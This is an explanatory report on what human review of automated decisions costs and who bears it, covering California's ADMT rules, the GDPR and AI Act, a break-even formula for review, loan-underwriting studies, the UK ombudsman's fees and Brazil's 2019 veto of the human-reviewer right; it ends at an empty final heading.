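# The cost of human review of automated decisions, and who pays it

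## What reviewing one automated decision involves and how to price it

In human review of an automated decision, a person examines a decision about someone that software has made or, in practice, settled. Lenders use such software to refuse loans, employers to screen job applications, health insurers to refuse to cover treatment, and online platforms to remove posts. Laws in the European Union, California and elsewhere give the person affected some claim to have a human look at the result. Reviewers must be paid, and many firms have asked regulators to narrow that claim. The cost of one review depends first on what the reviewer has to do.

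Suppose a woman applies online for a $5,000 loan. The lender's software reads her bank statements, misses one of her two salaries and scores her below the cut-off. Under prior review, the refusal goes to a loan officer before it takes effect. The officer compares the income figure with the statements, sees the second salary and approves the loan. The applicant notices only that the answer took a day longer. Under appeal review, the refusal goes out at once, and an employee reopens the file only after she suspects a mistake, finds out how to complain and sends in her payslips. The lender could also have an officer rework a sample, say one refusal in a hundred. Her file probably won't be in the sample, but the review may help later applicants if the officer finds several files with a missing salary and the lender repairs the software.

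### What makes a review meaningful

In any of these arrangements, the officer could rubber-stamp the software's output by clicking "confirm" without examining the case. The lender's records would still show a human review.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) are unusually exact about what counts as human involvement in a decision. They define automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making, wholly or substantially. A firm substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide "without human involvement". Review is meaningful if it meets the regulations' three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must analyse it along with any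 other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The loan officer can fail to meet any of these conditions. An officer who knows that a score is low, but not that the software takes income from lines in a bank statement, cannot interpret the output. One whose screen shows only the score cannot examine the case. One who needs a manager's signature for every reversal, and never gets it, has no authority. To meet the conditions, the lender has to train its officers, give them time to examine each case, and assign reviews to people senior enough to reverse a decision. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the work is likely to fall in practice on relatively "high-up" people, which would raise both the hourly price of a review and its length.

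A lender that meets the California test avoids other duties. If a qualified officer really examines every application, the lender's software is not ADMT, and the duties attached to ADMT (advance notice, a right to opt out, a right to an explanation) do not apply. Otherwise, the lender must in general let applicants opt out of the software, unless it offers them an appeal to a human reviewer. That reviewer needs the same understanding and authority as the officer, and must consider whatever the applicant sends in. The appeal must take few steps. A lender that uses ADMT must also explain, to an applicant who asks, how it used the output to decide. The explanation may include, for example, the role of a human whose part in the decision did not meet the test for human involvement.

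Firms have until January 1, 2027 to comply, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Earlier drafts of the definition covered more decisions, but the agency limited it to those made without human involvement, partly to "simplify implementation for businesses", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The definition contains no minimum time per case and no expected override rate (the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes), so an inspector has to judge from other evidence whether the officer did any analysis.

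European law has two main provisions on human review. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the data protection law known as the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view, and a way to contest the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, stay aware of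 automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses.

So Article 22 gives the refused applicant something close to appeal review, while Article 14, outside biometrics, does not require anyone to look at her particular file. The two articles also place duties on different firms. The maker of the software builds in the means of oversight, but the European Commission's *Article 26* leaves it to the deployer, here the lender, to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on makers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation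 bias. Even if the maker warns about over-reliance, for example, the lender still decides how many files an officer must clear.

Neither provision is quite settled. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and August 2028 for those in Annex I. Proposed changes to the GDPR are not yet law, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A draft from the Council, the body of member-state governments, appears to have dropped the proposed restructuring of Article 22, according to the digital-rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

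### Two formulas

The price of the loan officer's work comes from two short sums:

cost per review = reviewer's time × loaded wage (or the fee charged for the review)

cost per decision = cost per review × share of all decisions reviewed

The loaded wage is hourly pay plus what the employer spends on benefits, and in the United States multiplying pay by 1.4 gives a fair approximation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) put the average cost of a private-industry worker at $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, of which $32.82 was wages, a ratio of 1.43. The ratio is 1.46 for full-time workers ($54.00 over $36.97) and 1.25 for part-timers ($25.20 over $20.15), so 1.4 slightly understates the cost of a full-time reviewer and overstates that of a part-timer. It is much too low for a public agency, because the ratio for state and local governments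 is 1.63 ($66.45 over $40.67). The bureau will drop workers' compensation insurance from the series with its December 2026 data, which should lower the ratios a little. None of these ratios includes the reviewer's desk, software or supervisor, so an estimate based on 1.4 is closer to a minimum than to the full cost.

At average private-industry pay, the loaded wage is $32.82 × 1.4 = $45.95 an hour, so a lender would spend $19.91, or about $20, on a review that takes an average employee 26 minutes. The $20 is a calculated estimate, not a price anyone has charged.

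The number of files sent to the officer matters far more than the choice between a multiplier of 1.4 and 1.46. In the table, the lender refuses 40% of applicants, and one in twenty of those refused appeals. Both shares are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Share of all decisions reviewed | Cost per decision at $20 a review |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every application | 100% | $20.00 |
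| Prior review of refusals only | 40% | $8.00 |
| Appeal review | 2% | $0.40 |
| Sample of one refusal in a hundred | 0.4% | $0.08 |

An appeal probably takes longer than a first look, since the officer has to read new papers and write an answer. Even at $40 each, appeals would add only 80 cents to the average cost of a decision. A quoted cost of "human review" can therefore mislead if it doesn't specify the kind of review.

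In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) derive the same structure from a model of business workflows that software agents carry out. Their equation counts the machine cost for every decision and adds the difference between the human and machine cost for each decision passed to a person. With one decision per case, that second term is the cost-per-decision formula. Their equation also handles cases with many steps, which are common. The 251,734 purchasing cases they studied averaged 6.34 recorded events each. If a loan file passes through six automated steps, and each step goes to a person 5% of the time, the average file gets 0.3 reviews and costs $6 to review, or $1 per step.

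Pal and Bhattacharya then add a penalty for errors, but only for errors in the steps left to the software, so they in effect assume that the reviewer is always right. A rule for when review is worth its price has to allow for reviewer errors too.

### When a review pays for itself

Lonkar (2026) derives such a rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. The paper is theoretical and concerns software that reads bank statements and invoices, but the derivation does not depend on that setting.

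Let *e* be the error rate before review, *r* the error rate that remains after it, *c* the cost per review and *L* the loss from one error. If the lender lets the software's decision stand, the expected loss is *eL*. If an officer reviews it, the lender spends *c* for certain and the expected loss from the remaining errors is *rL*. Review is the better choice when *c* + *rL* is less than *eL*, and rearranging gives

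*e* − *r* > *c* / *L*

In words, the drop in the error rate must exceed the cost per review divided by the loss from an error.

Suppose that 5% of the lender's decisions are wrong, that review brings this down to 2%, and that each review costs $20. Reviewing a thousand decisions then costs $20,000 and removes 30 of the 50 errors, or about $667 per error removed. Review is worth the money only if an error costs more than that. Both error rates are assumptions, and better estimates can come only from experiments on real reviewers.

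If the officer changes nothing, *r* equals *e* and the left side of the rule is zero. The right side is above zero for any review that costs anything, however large the loss from an error. Such a review is therefore never worth its price as a way of preventing errors, even if it costs 20 cents and the decision concerns a heart operation.

Changing decisions doesn't prove that a reviewer adds value either. Lonkar distinguishes machine errors that the reviewer corrects, machine errors that the reviewer accepts, and correct outputs that the reviewer needlessly changes. The last kind goes into *r*. If 5% of decisions are wrong, an officer who overturns 4% of all decisions, 3.5 points of them rightly and half a point wrongly, lowers the error rate to 2%. An officer who overturns 10% at random fixes half a point of errors and spoils 9.5 points of good decisions, which raises the error rate to 14%.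 The second officer would look more independent in an audit that counted only overrides.

When a review costs more than the mistake it could correct, no error rate can justify it. If a mistake costs someone $15, a $20 review costs $5 more than it saves, even if the software is always wrong and the officer always corrects it.

Under the same rule, whether review is worth its cost also depends on which cases reach the officer. People who appeal tend to have some reason to, so their files probably contain more errors than average. Suppose that 30% of appealed refusals are wrong and that review cuts this to 10%. The break-even loss then falls to $20 ÷ 0.20 = $100. With the table's shares, a thousand applications lead to 20 appeals, and reviewing them costs $400 and removes four errors. Prior review of all thousand removes 30. Appeal review therefore costs much less per error removed, but in this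 example it leaves 46 of the 50 errors uncorrected, including those affecting people who never suspected a mistake.

Reviewing a sample needs different accounting because most of the benefit is to files outside the sample. Reviewing the sample in the table, four files out of a thousand applications, costs $80 and can correct at most four errors. But if the reviewer finds the missing-salary fault in those files, repairing it may prevent dozens more.

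The rule leaves out delay in the queue, differences in skill between reviewers, and errors that come in clusters, all of which Lonkar mentions. It also leaves out the wait that prior review imposes on every applicant, including those whom the software judged correctly. Finally, it omits the value some people place on a hearing for its own sake, which is arguably part of what Article 22 protects when it guarantees the chance to express a view.

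### Whose loss counts

So far *L* has included everyone's losses from an error, but the lender has no particular reason to count losses that fall on others. Suppose a wrongly refused applicant borrows elsewhere at a worse rate and pays $900 more in interest, while the lender loses $100 of profit. The total loss of $1,000 is above the $667 threshold, so the review is worth doing. But a lender that counts only its own $100 loss, which is far below the threshold, would conclude that it isn't.

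If review reduces errors by three points, a $1,000 loss justifies spending up to $30 on a review, which buys 39 minutes of an officer's time at $45.95 an hour. A $100 loss justifies $3, or just under four minutes, so a lender that counts only its own losses would skip the 26-minute review. If the law requires a review, the lender has reason to buy the shortest one the regulator will accept. Even a rubber stamp, which is worthless under the break-even rule, can be worth something to the lender if it satisfies the regulator.

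Firms still have an incentive to catch errors that cost them money. When the software wrongly approves a loan and the borrower defaults, the lender bears the loss. If that loss is $3,000, the lender has ample reason to pay for a $20 check even if no law requires one. The incentive is weak for wrongful refusals, the errors an applicant would complain about. Fines, lawsuits and bad publicity can strengthen it by making the firm bear part of the applicant's loss.

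California's regulations make a related comparison from the consumer's side. To limit how much effort a firm must put into answering some consumer requests, the California Privacy Protection Agency weighs the firm's time and resources against the foreseeable impact on the consumer of not responding. The effort is disproportionate only if it significantly outweighs that impact, and a firm that never set up adequate procedures cannot claim that it is. In an example close to the missing salary, the agency says the burden of correcting inaccurate information may well be justified when refusing to correct it would lead to the denial of services or opportunities.

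By law, the firm that uses the software provides the reviewer. The GDPR assigns this duty to the "controller", the organisation that decides how the data are used; the AI Act assigns it to the deployer; and California requires the business to designate someone. Other people may still bear the cost. If a lender reviews all its refusals at a cost of $8 averaged over every application it receives, and recovers the money from the 60% of applicants it approves, it adds $13.33 to the price of each loan ($8 ÷ 0.6). A salaried officer with a quota may work unpaid evenings to finish the reviews. The applicant also loses time. Two hours of finding payslips and writing a complaint, valued at the average hourly wage of $32.82, come to about $66, over three times what the lender spends on the officer.

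The cost can also take the form of uncorrected errors. If the lender cuts the review from 26 minutes to four and the officer then catches no errors, the lender saves about $17 a file and loses $3 in forgone profit (3% of $100). Applicants lose an average of $27 a file (3% of $900), which doesn't appear in the lender's accounts.

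## Consumer credit: reviewing refused loans

Whether a person looks at a loan application before the lender refuses it depends mostly on how clear a result the software gives. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study from a Berlin internet research institute, describes the usual arrangement in German banks. A credit bureau typically turns a person's debts, income and repayment record into a score, which the bank feeds into a model that sorts applications like a traffic light. The bank approves green applications, refuses red ones, and sends yellow ones to a risk analyst, who reads the file and decides. Front-desk employees can see the score but can't overturn a clear result, so talking to them doesn't count as meaningful review. *Automated Loan Decisioning*, from the software vendor dotData, describes the same three queues for car loans and notes that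 applications in the yellow queue often end with the lender refusing or the applicant giving up.

Under this arrangement, analysts review the cases where the software is unsure, which aren't necessarily the cases where it is wrong. A large mistake can be harder to catch than a small one. Take again the applicant whose second salary the software missed. If that salary is small, she may land in yellow, where an analyst may find it. If it is half her income, she lands in red, and no analyst reviews her application.

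Staff sometimes get round the automated result. One bank adviser told HIIG about parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker said to process their application manually. They got a human review because an employee thought to ask for one.

Some lenders now make most of their loans with no employee involved. Upstart, an American company whose software decides loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that this was true of 91% of its 428,000 loans in the third quarter of 2025 (Fintool, 2025). The figure covers only loans that borrowers received, so it leaves out refusals. It also rules out only intervention "from the company", according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, so a partner bank might still have looked at some of the files. Khoei, who studies why lenders hold back from full automation,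 notes that some lenders still leave most decisions to people.

### What half an hour costs on a small loan and on a mortgage

Many of the published underwriting times come from companies that sell software to replace underwriters, and they vary widely. CUInsight's *Rethinking credit decisions at scale*, which promotes automated lending to credit unions, gives 5 to 10 minutes for a traditional credit decision. dotData estimates that an underwriter gets through 80 to 120 applications a month, which would mean 87 to 130 minutes each in a full-time month of about 173 hours. The figures probably differ so much because the first covers only the decision and the second includes everything else an underwriter does.

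In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. A loan officer there meets each applicant online for about 30 minutes before deciding, then writes up the reasons.

Underwriters' pay is harder to estimate. dotData puts the cost of underwriting a car loan at $40 to $70 per application, before document processing, funding and compliance. Combined with its workload figures, this implies a monthly cost per underwriter of $4,800 (120 applications at $40) to $5,600 (80 at $70). Dividing by 173 hours gives a loaded wage of $28 to $32 an hour, or $20 to $23 in pay. That pay is far below the private-industry average of $32.82, so the vendor may have junior staff in mind, or its estimates may be inconsistent. The costs below use the average loaded wage, $45.95 an hour, as a stand-in for an underwriter's.

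Upstart's accounts give a rough guide to the lender's margin on a small loan. Its net income in that quarter was $32 million on 428,000 loans, or about $75 per loan, and the average loan was about $6,800 ($2.9 billion ÷ 428,000). For the mortgage, the table uses an assumed margin of 1% on a $300,000 loan, or $3,000. That figure and the eight-hour mortgage review are invented for illustration.

| Time per review | Where the time comes from | Cost per review (calculated) | Share of $75 earned on a small loan | Share of $3,000 earned on a mortgage |
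|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 minutes | Vendor's estimate (CUInsight) | $3.83–$7.66 | 5–10% | 0.1–0.3% |
| 30 minutes | Reported meeting time (Chen and colleagues) | $22.98 | 31% | 0.8% |
| 87–130 minutes | Calculated from a vendor's workload estimate (dotData) | $66–$100 | 88–133% | 2–3% |
| 8 hours | Assumed for a full mortgage file | $368 | 490% | 12% |

The same half hour of review costs almost a third of the profit on the small loan and less than 1% of the profit on the mortgage. Even if the mortgage lender earned only $400 per loan instead of the invented $3,000, the review would cost less than 6% of the profit. Profit tends to grow with the size of the loan, while reading a bank statement takes about as long whether the applicant wants $5,000 or $300,000.

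The small lender is somewhat worse off than the table shows, because it earns nothing on the applications it refuses. If it refuses 40% of applicants, as in the earlier example, and an officer spends half an hour on every application, the reviews cost $38.30 per loan made ($22.98 ÷ 0.6), or half the profit. If officers review only appeals, and one refused applicant in twenty appeals, the cost falls to 77 cents per loan, or 1% of the profit. When Brazil's government removed the right to a human reviewer, it argued that human review would restrict credit. That argument is plausible for very small loans if officers review every application before a decision, but it is weak if they review only appeals, unless far more people appeal.

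### When the score is the decision

On 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, the EU Court of Justice largely prevented banks from avoiding Article 22 of the GDPR by buying their scores from someone else. The bureau could otherwise argue that it only calculates the scores, and the bank that it only consults them.

The claimant was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't refused the loan, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score was calculated.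 The Hamburg data protection commissioner issued an opinion the same day on what the ruling meant for AI applications more widely, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

Under the ruling, it is a poor defence to have a bank's analyst approve whatever the score suggests, because the bank is still drawing strongly on the score and the bureau is still making the decision. Either the bank has to pay for analysts who weigh the score against other evidence, or the bureau has to bring its scoring under one of Article 22's exceptions and pay for the safeguards that go with it.

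National authorities have since applied the same reasoning, though not always to the same party. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that the Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 in damages to a man whose SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance. In Austria, the credit bureau KSV1870 described its scores as "merely recommendations". PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the data protection authority disagreed and found the automated scoring unlawful, but let an energy supplier keep deciding contracts automatically because the supplier had a legitimate need for efficiency. On that view, the bureau bears the cost of review, not the company that turned the customer away.

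### The new right to human intervention

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives refused applicants a more direct claim against the lender. If the lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can demand human intervention. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, let the applicant give their view, and review the assessment and the decision if asked. A lender that refuses someone must also tell them that it used automated processing and that they have this right.

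The word "involves" makes the right broader than the one in Article 22, which covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A bank can't avoid the directive by having an analyst glance at the yellow file. The directive leaves out mortgages, however, which is a little odd because mortgage lenders could most easily afford the review. It also guarantees only a second look, after which the lender can still refuse the loan.

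Member states had until November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and lenders have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. Two weeks is too short to show how many refused applicants will use the right or how long each request will take. In HIIG's earlier interviews, some employees of German banks didn't know whether their bank's system followed fixed rules or used AI (most used fixed rules), and many lacked the technical understanding to judge its recommendations. Such employees can't explain the system's logic to a customer, so the bank has to train people before it can offer the review.

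For a rough estimate of what the right might cost, suppose that each request takes an hour, at $45.95, and that one refused applicant in twenty requests a review. With the same 40% refusal rate, requests would cost 92 cents per application and $1.53 per loan made, about 2% of the profit on a small loan. If half of all refused applicants requested a review, the cost would be $15.32 per loan, or 20% of the profit. The US wage is only a stand-in for European ones, but the main uncertainty is how many people would ask. Lenders have some control over that number and can reduce their review costs by making the notice hard to find in the refusal letter.

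Companies that don't adequately explain automated credit refusals can be fined. *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a notice from the Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), confirms a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. When the customers asked for reasons, the company's answers fell short of what the law requires. The commissioner fined it for those answers, not for the absence of a human reviewer. The fine would have been higher if the company hadn't cooperated and improved its procedures. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports that the Berlin commissioner had earlier fined a bank €300,000, also for failing to explain an automated card refusal.

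At an assumed €20 a review, €492,000 would pay for 24,600 reviews. The comparison is rough, because a review doesn't by itself produce a legally adequate explanation, though an employee who has read the file is much better able to write one.

### Do loan officers' overrides improve decisions?

All these sums rest on the assumption that the reviewer does some good. The best-known early test came from trade credit, where a supplier lets a business customer pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019, final version 2020), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a platform whose software recommended a credit limit for each customer. Half of the 428 lenders, chosen at random, got a slider to adjust the limit using their own expertise and private information. The lenders with the slider departed from the software's recommendations by 18% more than the others did.

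Their customers went on to pay more reliably than the control group's. But the improvement came entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence, on which the software presumably had little data. For other customers, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk, except when several lenders were competing for the same customer. In those cases, lenders with the slider took on worse risks and won more orders. They may well have accepted this trade-off deliberately, since the software only predicted late payment and suppliers also want to make sales.

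Private knowledge may not explain the gain. *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, points out that lenders departed from the software mostly on newer clients, whom they had had little time to get to know. It also considers salience as an explanation, since the slider may have just drawn lenders' attention to their credit limits. If so, a lender might get some of the benefit from a cheap prompt, without paying for expertise.

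When underwriters decide on their own, they can do worse than software. In a car-lending experiment reported in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting, with 6.8% fewer defaults. The lender was one of the ten largest in the business, according to the paper's slides, and an earlier version (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) gives the sample as 140,000 randomly assigned applications. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and the gap came mainly from complex ones. This casts some doubt on the traffic-light arrangement, which sends the difficult files to people.

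However, Jansen and colleagues tested people in place of software, while a reviewer checks the software's decisions. Chen and colleagues studied a closer case, a Chinese lender that had automated every decision from 2021 to mid-2023, then hired experienced loan officers to make the final decision on each of the software's recommendations. The researchers compared the profit on each loan approved in 2024 with the profit they calculated for the software's recommended amount, rate and term, and found that the officers increased profit on average.

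Loan officers didn't reliably improve on the software's results. The difference between the officer's result and the software's had a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent, or 18,000 yuan on a loan of 300,000 yuan. Officers did better when their notes included information the software couldn't easily detect, such as a family's willingness to help or an explanation for a lawsuit. Each such factor was associated with a gain of 3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation, or roughly 630 to 1,350 yuan on that loan. Officers did worse with borrowers from their home town, and when they had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. These and similar conflicts of interest were associated with losses of about 1,750 to 2,900 yuan. Tiredness at peak hours and around holidays, and distrust of the software, were associated with losses of about 680 to 4,300 yuan. The yuan amounts are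 calculated, and the underlying results are correlations.

On loans of this size, the officer's state of mind can matter more than the cost of the half hour. A lender that gives each officer more files may lose more through bad decisions by tired officers than it saves in wages. Incentives are also hard to fix. In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on loan quality, including defaults, as well as quantity. Afterwards, conflicts of interest did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the software did more.

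The study covers only approved loans, which seriously limits what it can show about refusals. If an officer wrongly turned someone down, the lost profit isn't in the data. Lenders have the same problem with their own records, since they can see which borrowers defaulted but normally can't see which refused applicants would have repaid.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes another field experiment, which provides evidence on wrongful refusals. The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually the right choice, and disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. Some loan evaluators could also see which factors had driven its recommendation. They didn't override it much more often than the others, but they chose better cases to override, especially those in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict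 each other. Wrongful refusals fell, without a significant rise in bad loans.

Wrongful refusals fell because evaluators were shown the reasons, which the Consumer Credit Directive already requires European lenders to have ready for applicants who ask. In Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment at a major Asian microloan company, evaluators improved when they had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. The combination also reduced gender bias. This kind of review probably takes longer, because evaluators have more to read.

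A reviewer can also refuse a loan that the software would have approved. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a legal analysis, describes what could happen when software flags its own prediction as uncertain and passes the file to a person. In its most troubling scenario, the software predicts in favour of approval but the lender refuses the loan. If such overrides affect a protected group more often, its members would have been better off without a reviewer. This scenario is hypothetical, though the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run a lending experiment on how people oversee biased software. Reviewing loans on appeal largely avoids this risk, because the applicant has already been refused.

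### The price of an outside reviewer, and who pays

In Britain, a customer who can't resolve a complaint with a lender can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the lender pays for the outside review. The Service's *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* sets the fee at £680 per case, which firms generally owe whether they win or lose. If a professional representative brought the case and the firm wins, the firm's fee drops to £500 and the representative pays £260. Each firm has an allowance of £2,000, so a small lender with two ordinary cases a year pays no case fees, and one with three pays £40.

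The fee doesn't cover the whole cost, which the ombudsman budgets at £991 per case for 2026/27, down from a forecast £1,219 the year before. Financial firms cover much of the rest through an £86 million levy, or £323 for each of the 266,500 cases the ombudsman plans to resolve. Its 1,523 investigators would each resolve 175 cases, spending about nine hours on each in a 1,600-hour working year. These cases include insurance disputes, fraud and complaints about unaffordable lending, so £680 is the price of an independent review of a financial complaint in general, though reviewing a refused loan might take less work.

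Even so, the fee is at least nine times Upstart's profit on an average loan, before converting pounds into dollars. This gives a lender a good reason to handle complaints properly itself. Spending an extra £20 on each in-house review pays for itself if it keeps one complaint in 34 away from the ombudsman. The fee also gives the lender a reason to settle a £300 complaint that it thinks it would win. The ombudsman plans to introduce fees that depend on how far a case goes, which would strengthen the incentive to settle early. Demand may be growing too. The ombudsman expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026), compared with the 199,000 it budgeted for in 2026/27.

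A lender that can raise its prices will pass at least part of these costs on to borrowers. The $38.30 for prior review of every application would add about 0.6% to Upstart's average loan of $6,800 and 7.7% to a $500 loan. If the law caps the interest rate, the lender may have to absorb the cost or stop making the smallest loans. But a cap can also make review more attractive. The Chinese company brought its loan officers back partly because a 24% limit stopped it from charging risky borrowers more, so it had to get better at identifying them.

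Removing human underwriters doesn't necessarily make loans cheaper. In the car-loan experiment, the machine-underwritten loans had higher interest rates and fewer defaults. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the human underwriters' poor performance to their habit of underpricing loans to win business, which the lender counted as a mistake but which saved borrowers money.

An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan can complain to the ombudsman for free, but the process is slow. The ombudsman aims to resolve half of its cases within three months and 80% within six, excluding a backlog of car-finance claims. Someone who needs $5,000 to repair a car for work will have to find the money elsewhere long before then.

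## Brazil's removal of the human reviewer, and proposals in Britain and the EU

A Brazilian who is refused a loan by software alone can demand a review, but the lender may use software for that too. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, originally gave her the right to a human reviewer. The government removed that right in 2019, arguing that human review would make business models unworkable, restrict credit and affect inflation. Its published reasons contain no figures, so anyone who wants to test them needs data from other sources.

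### How the human reviewer came and went

Congress passed the LGPD in 2018 with a right to have a "natural person" (a human being) review automated decisions. That December the outgoing president, Michel Temer, amended the law by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into ordinary law. The measure kept the right to a review but dropped the requirement that a natural person carry it out, as Nazareno and Pinheiro note in a summary published by the Chamber of Deputies. The memorandum sent with the draft, Colnago Junior's *EM nº 00239/2018 MP* (2018), explains why Brazil urgently needed a data protection authority but gives no reason for dropping the human reviewer.

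Congress then voted to restore the human reviewer. A committee held hearings, received 176 amendments and approved a revised text on 7 May 2019, according to Mondaq's *Provisional Measure That Amends The General Data Protection Law Follows Proceedings* (2019). The Senate passed the bill on 29 May, according to *Provisional Measure That Amends The General Data Protection Law Is Approved*, by the law firm TozziniFreire Advogados. Under the bill, a natural person would again carry out the review, following rules from the new data protection authority, which would have to consider the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of data it processed.

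President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that clause on 8 July. His reasons, in the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), run as follows:

1. Opening "any and every" solely automated decision to human review would make the current business plans of many companies unworkable, especially those of startups.
2. It would also affect how financial institutions analyse credit risk, and their new business models.
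3. Consumers would therefore get less credit on worse terms. Bolsonaro mentioned the quality of guarantees, the volume of lending and the make-up of prices.
4. These changes would in turn affect inflation and the conduct of monetary policy.

Four bodies had asked for the veto: the Ministry of the Economy, the Ministry of Science, Technology, Innovation and Communications, the Office of the Comptroller General, and the Central Bank. The Central Bank's president, Roberto Campos Neto, made his request in a letter of 26 June, filed with *EM nº 00239/2018 MP*. The presidency approached the Comptroller General's office only on 2 July, six days before the deadline, and asked it to focus on a different clause, about data sharing by public bodies. The presidency's own security office saw no reason to veto anything on information-security grounds.

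It is harder to establish which companies lobbied for the veto. The file contains a 3 July email in which camara-e.net, a trade association for Brazilian e-commerce, asked Bolsonaro to consider its attached comments on the bill. The email shows that online businesses were lobbying on the bill five days before the veto, but its text doesn't mention human review, so it doesn't show that they wanted this clause removed.

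A civil-society coalition asked Congress to overturn at least three of Bolsonaro's nine vetoes to the bill, according to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*. The coalition argued that automated decisions can go wrong through bad data analysis or bad system design, and that companies already used them to decide who got credit or a job. On 24 September Congress overturned five of the vetoes and upheld three. On 2 October it upheld the remaining one, on human review. Overturning it would have required the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators. Another machine could now do the review, according to *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), by the state-owned technology company Serpro.

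### How many people would ask?

Bolsonaro gave no cost per review, no estimate of the number of requests and no forecast of lost lending. Campos Neto's letter has no figures either, though he enclosed two technical notes and a legal opinion. The presidency later refused to release the legal opinions behind the veto, citing lawyers' professional secrecy. It told the requester to seek the technical notes from the bodies that wrote them.

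The cost of human review depends mostly on the number of requests, because a company pays a reviewer only when someone asks for one. Bolsonaro objected that every automated decision would be open to review, but the government could have looked for evidence on how often people request one. A 2011 Brazilian law on credit registers already let borrowers request a review of a fully automated decision, though not necessarily by a person, and the GDPR had applied in the EU for more than a year.

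Complaints to Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, are a later and very indirect clue to what human review would cost. Since July 2024 the ANPD has received about 400 complaints and 100 requests a month, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026). This is roughly 6,000 a year, covering every kind of data protection problem, in a country of more than 200 million people. If all of them concerned refused loans and each took an hour to review at the US loaded wage of $45.95, the annual cost would be about $276,000. Companies presumably hear from many more people than the regulator does. With a hundred times as many requests, the cost would be about $28 million. More people might also ask for a review if they expected a human to answer.

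The effect on credit can be calculated in the same way. The table uses the half-hour review and 40% refusal rate from the consumer credit examples, and assumes that borrowers pay the whole cost. All the figures are calculated from an American wage and invented shares of applicants.

| Share of refused applicants who ask | Reviews per 1,000 applications | Cost per loan made | Share of a $6,800 loan | Share of a $500 loan |
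|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | $0.15 | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 20 | $0.77 | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 80 | $3.06 | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 400 | $15.32 | 0.23% | 3.1% |

If one refused applicant in twenty asks for review, the cost is too small to have much effect on lending. If every refused applicant asks, it adds less than a quarter of one percent to the larger loan but 3.1% to the $500 loan, which could make some lending unprofitable. Brazilian wages are lower than American ones, but many Brazilian loans are smaller too, and the burden depends on the ratio of wages to loan size.

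Lenders could receive large numbers of requests, because exercising these rights is free under the LGPD and a claims company or an AI system could send requests on behalf of thousands of people. A government worried about that could have set a time limit for requests or allowed lenders to reject repeated ones, both much narrower remedies than removing the human reviewer altogether.

### Startups, risk and inflation

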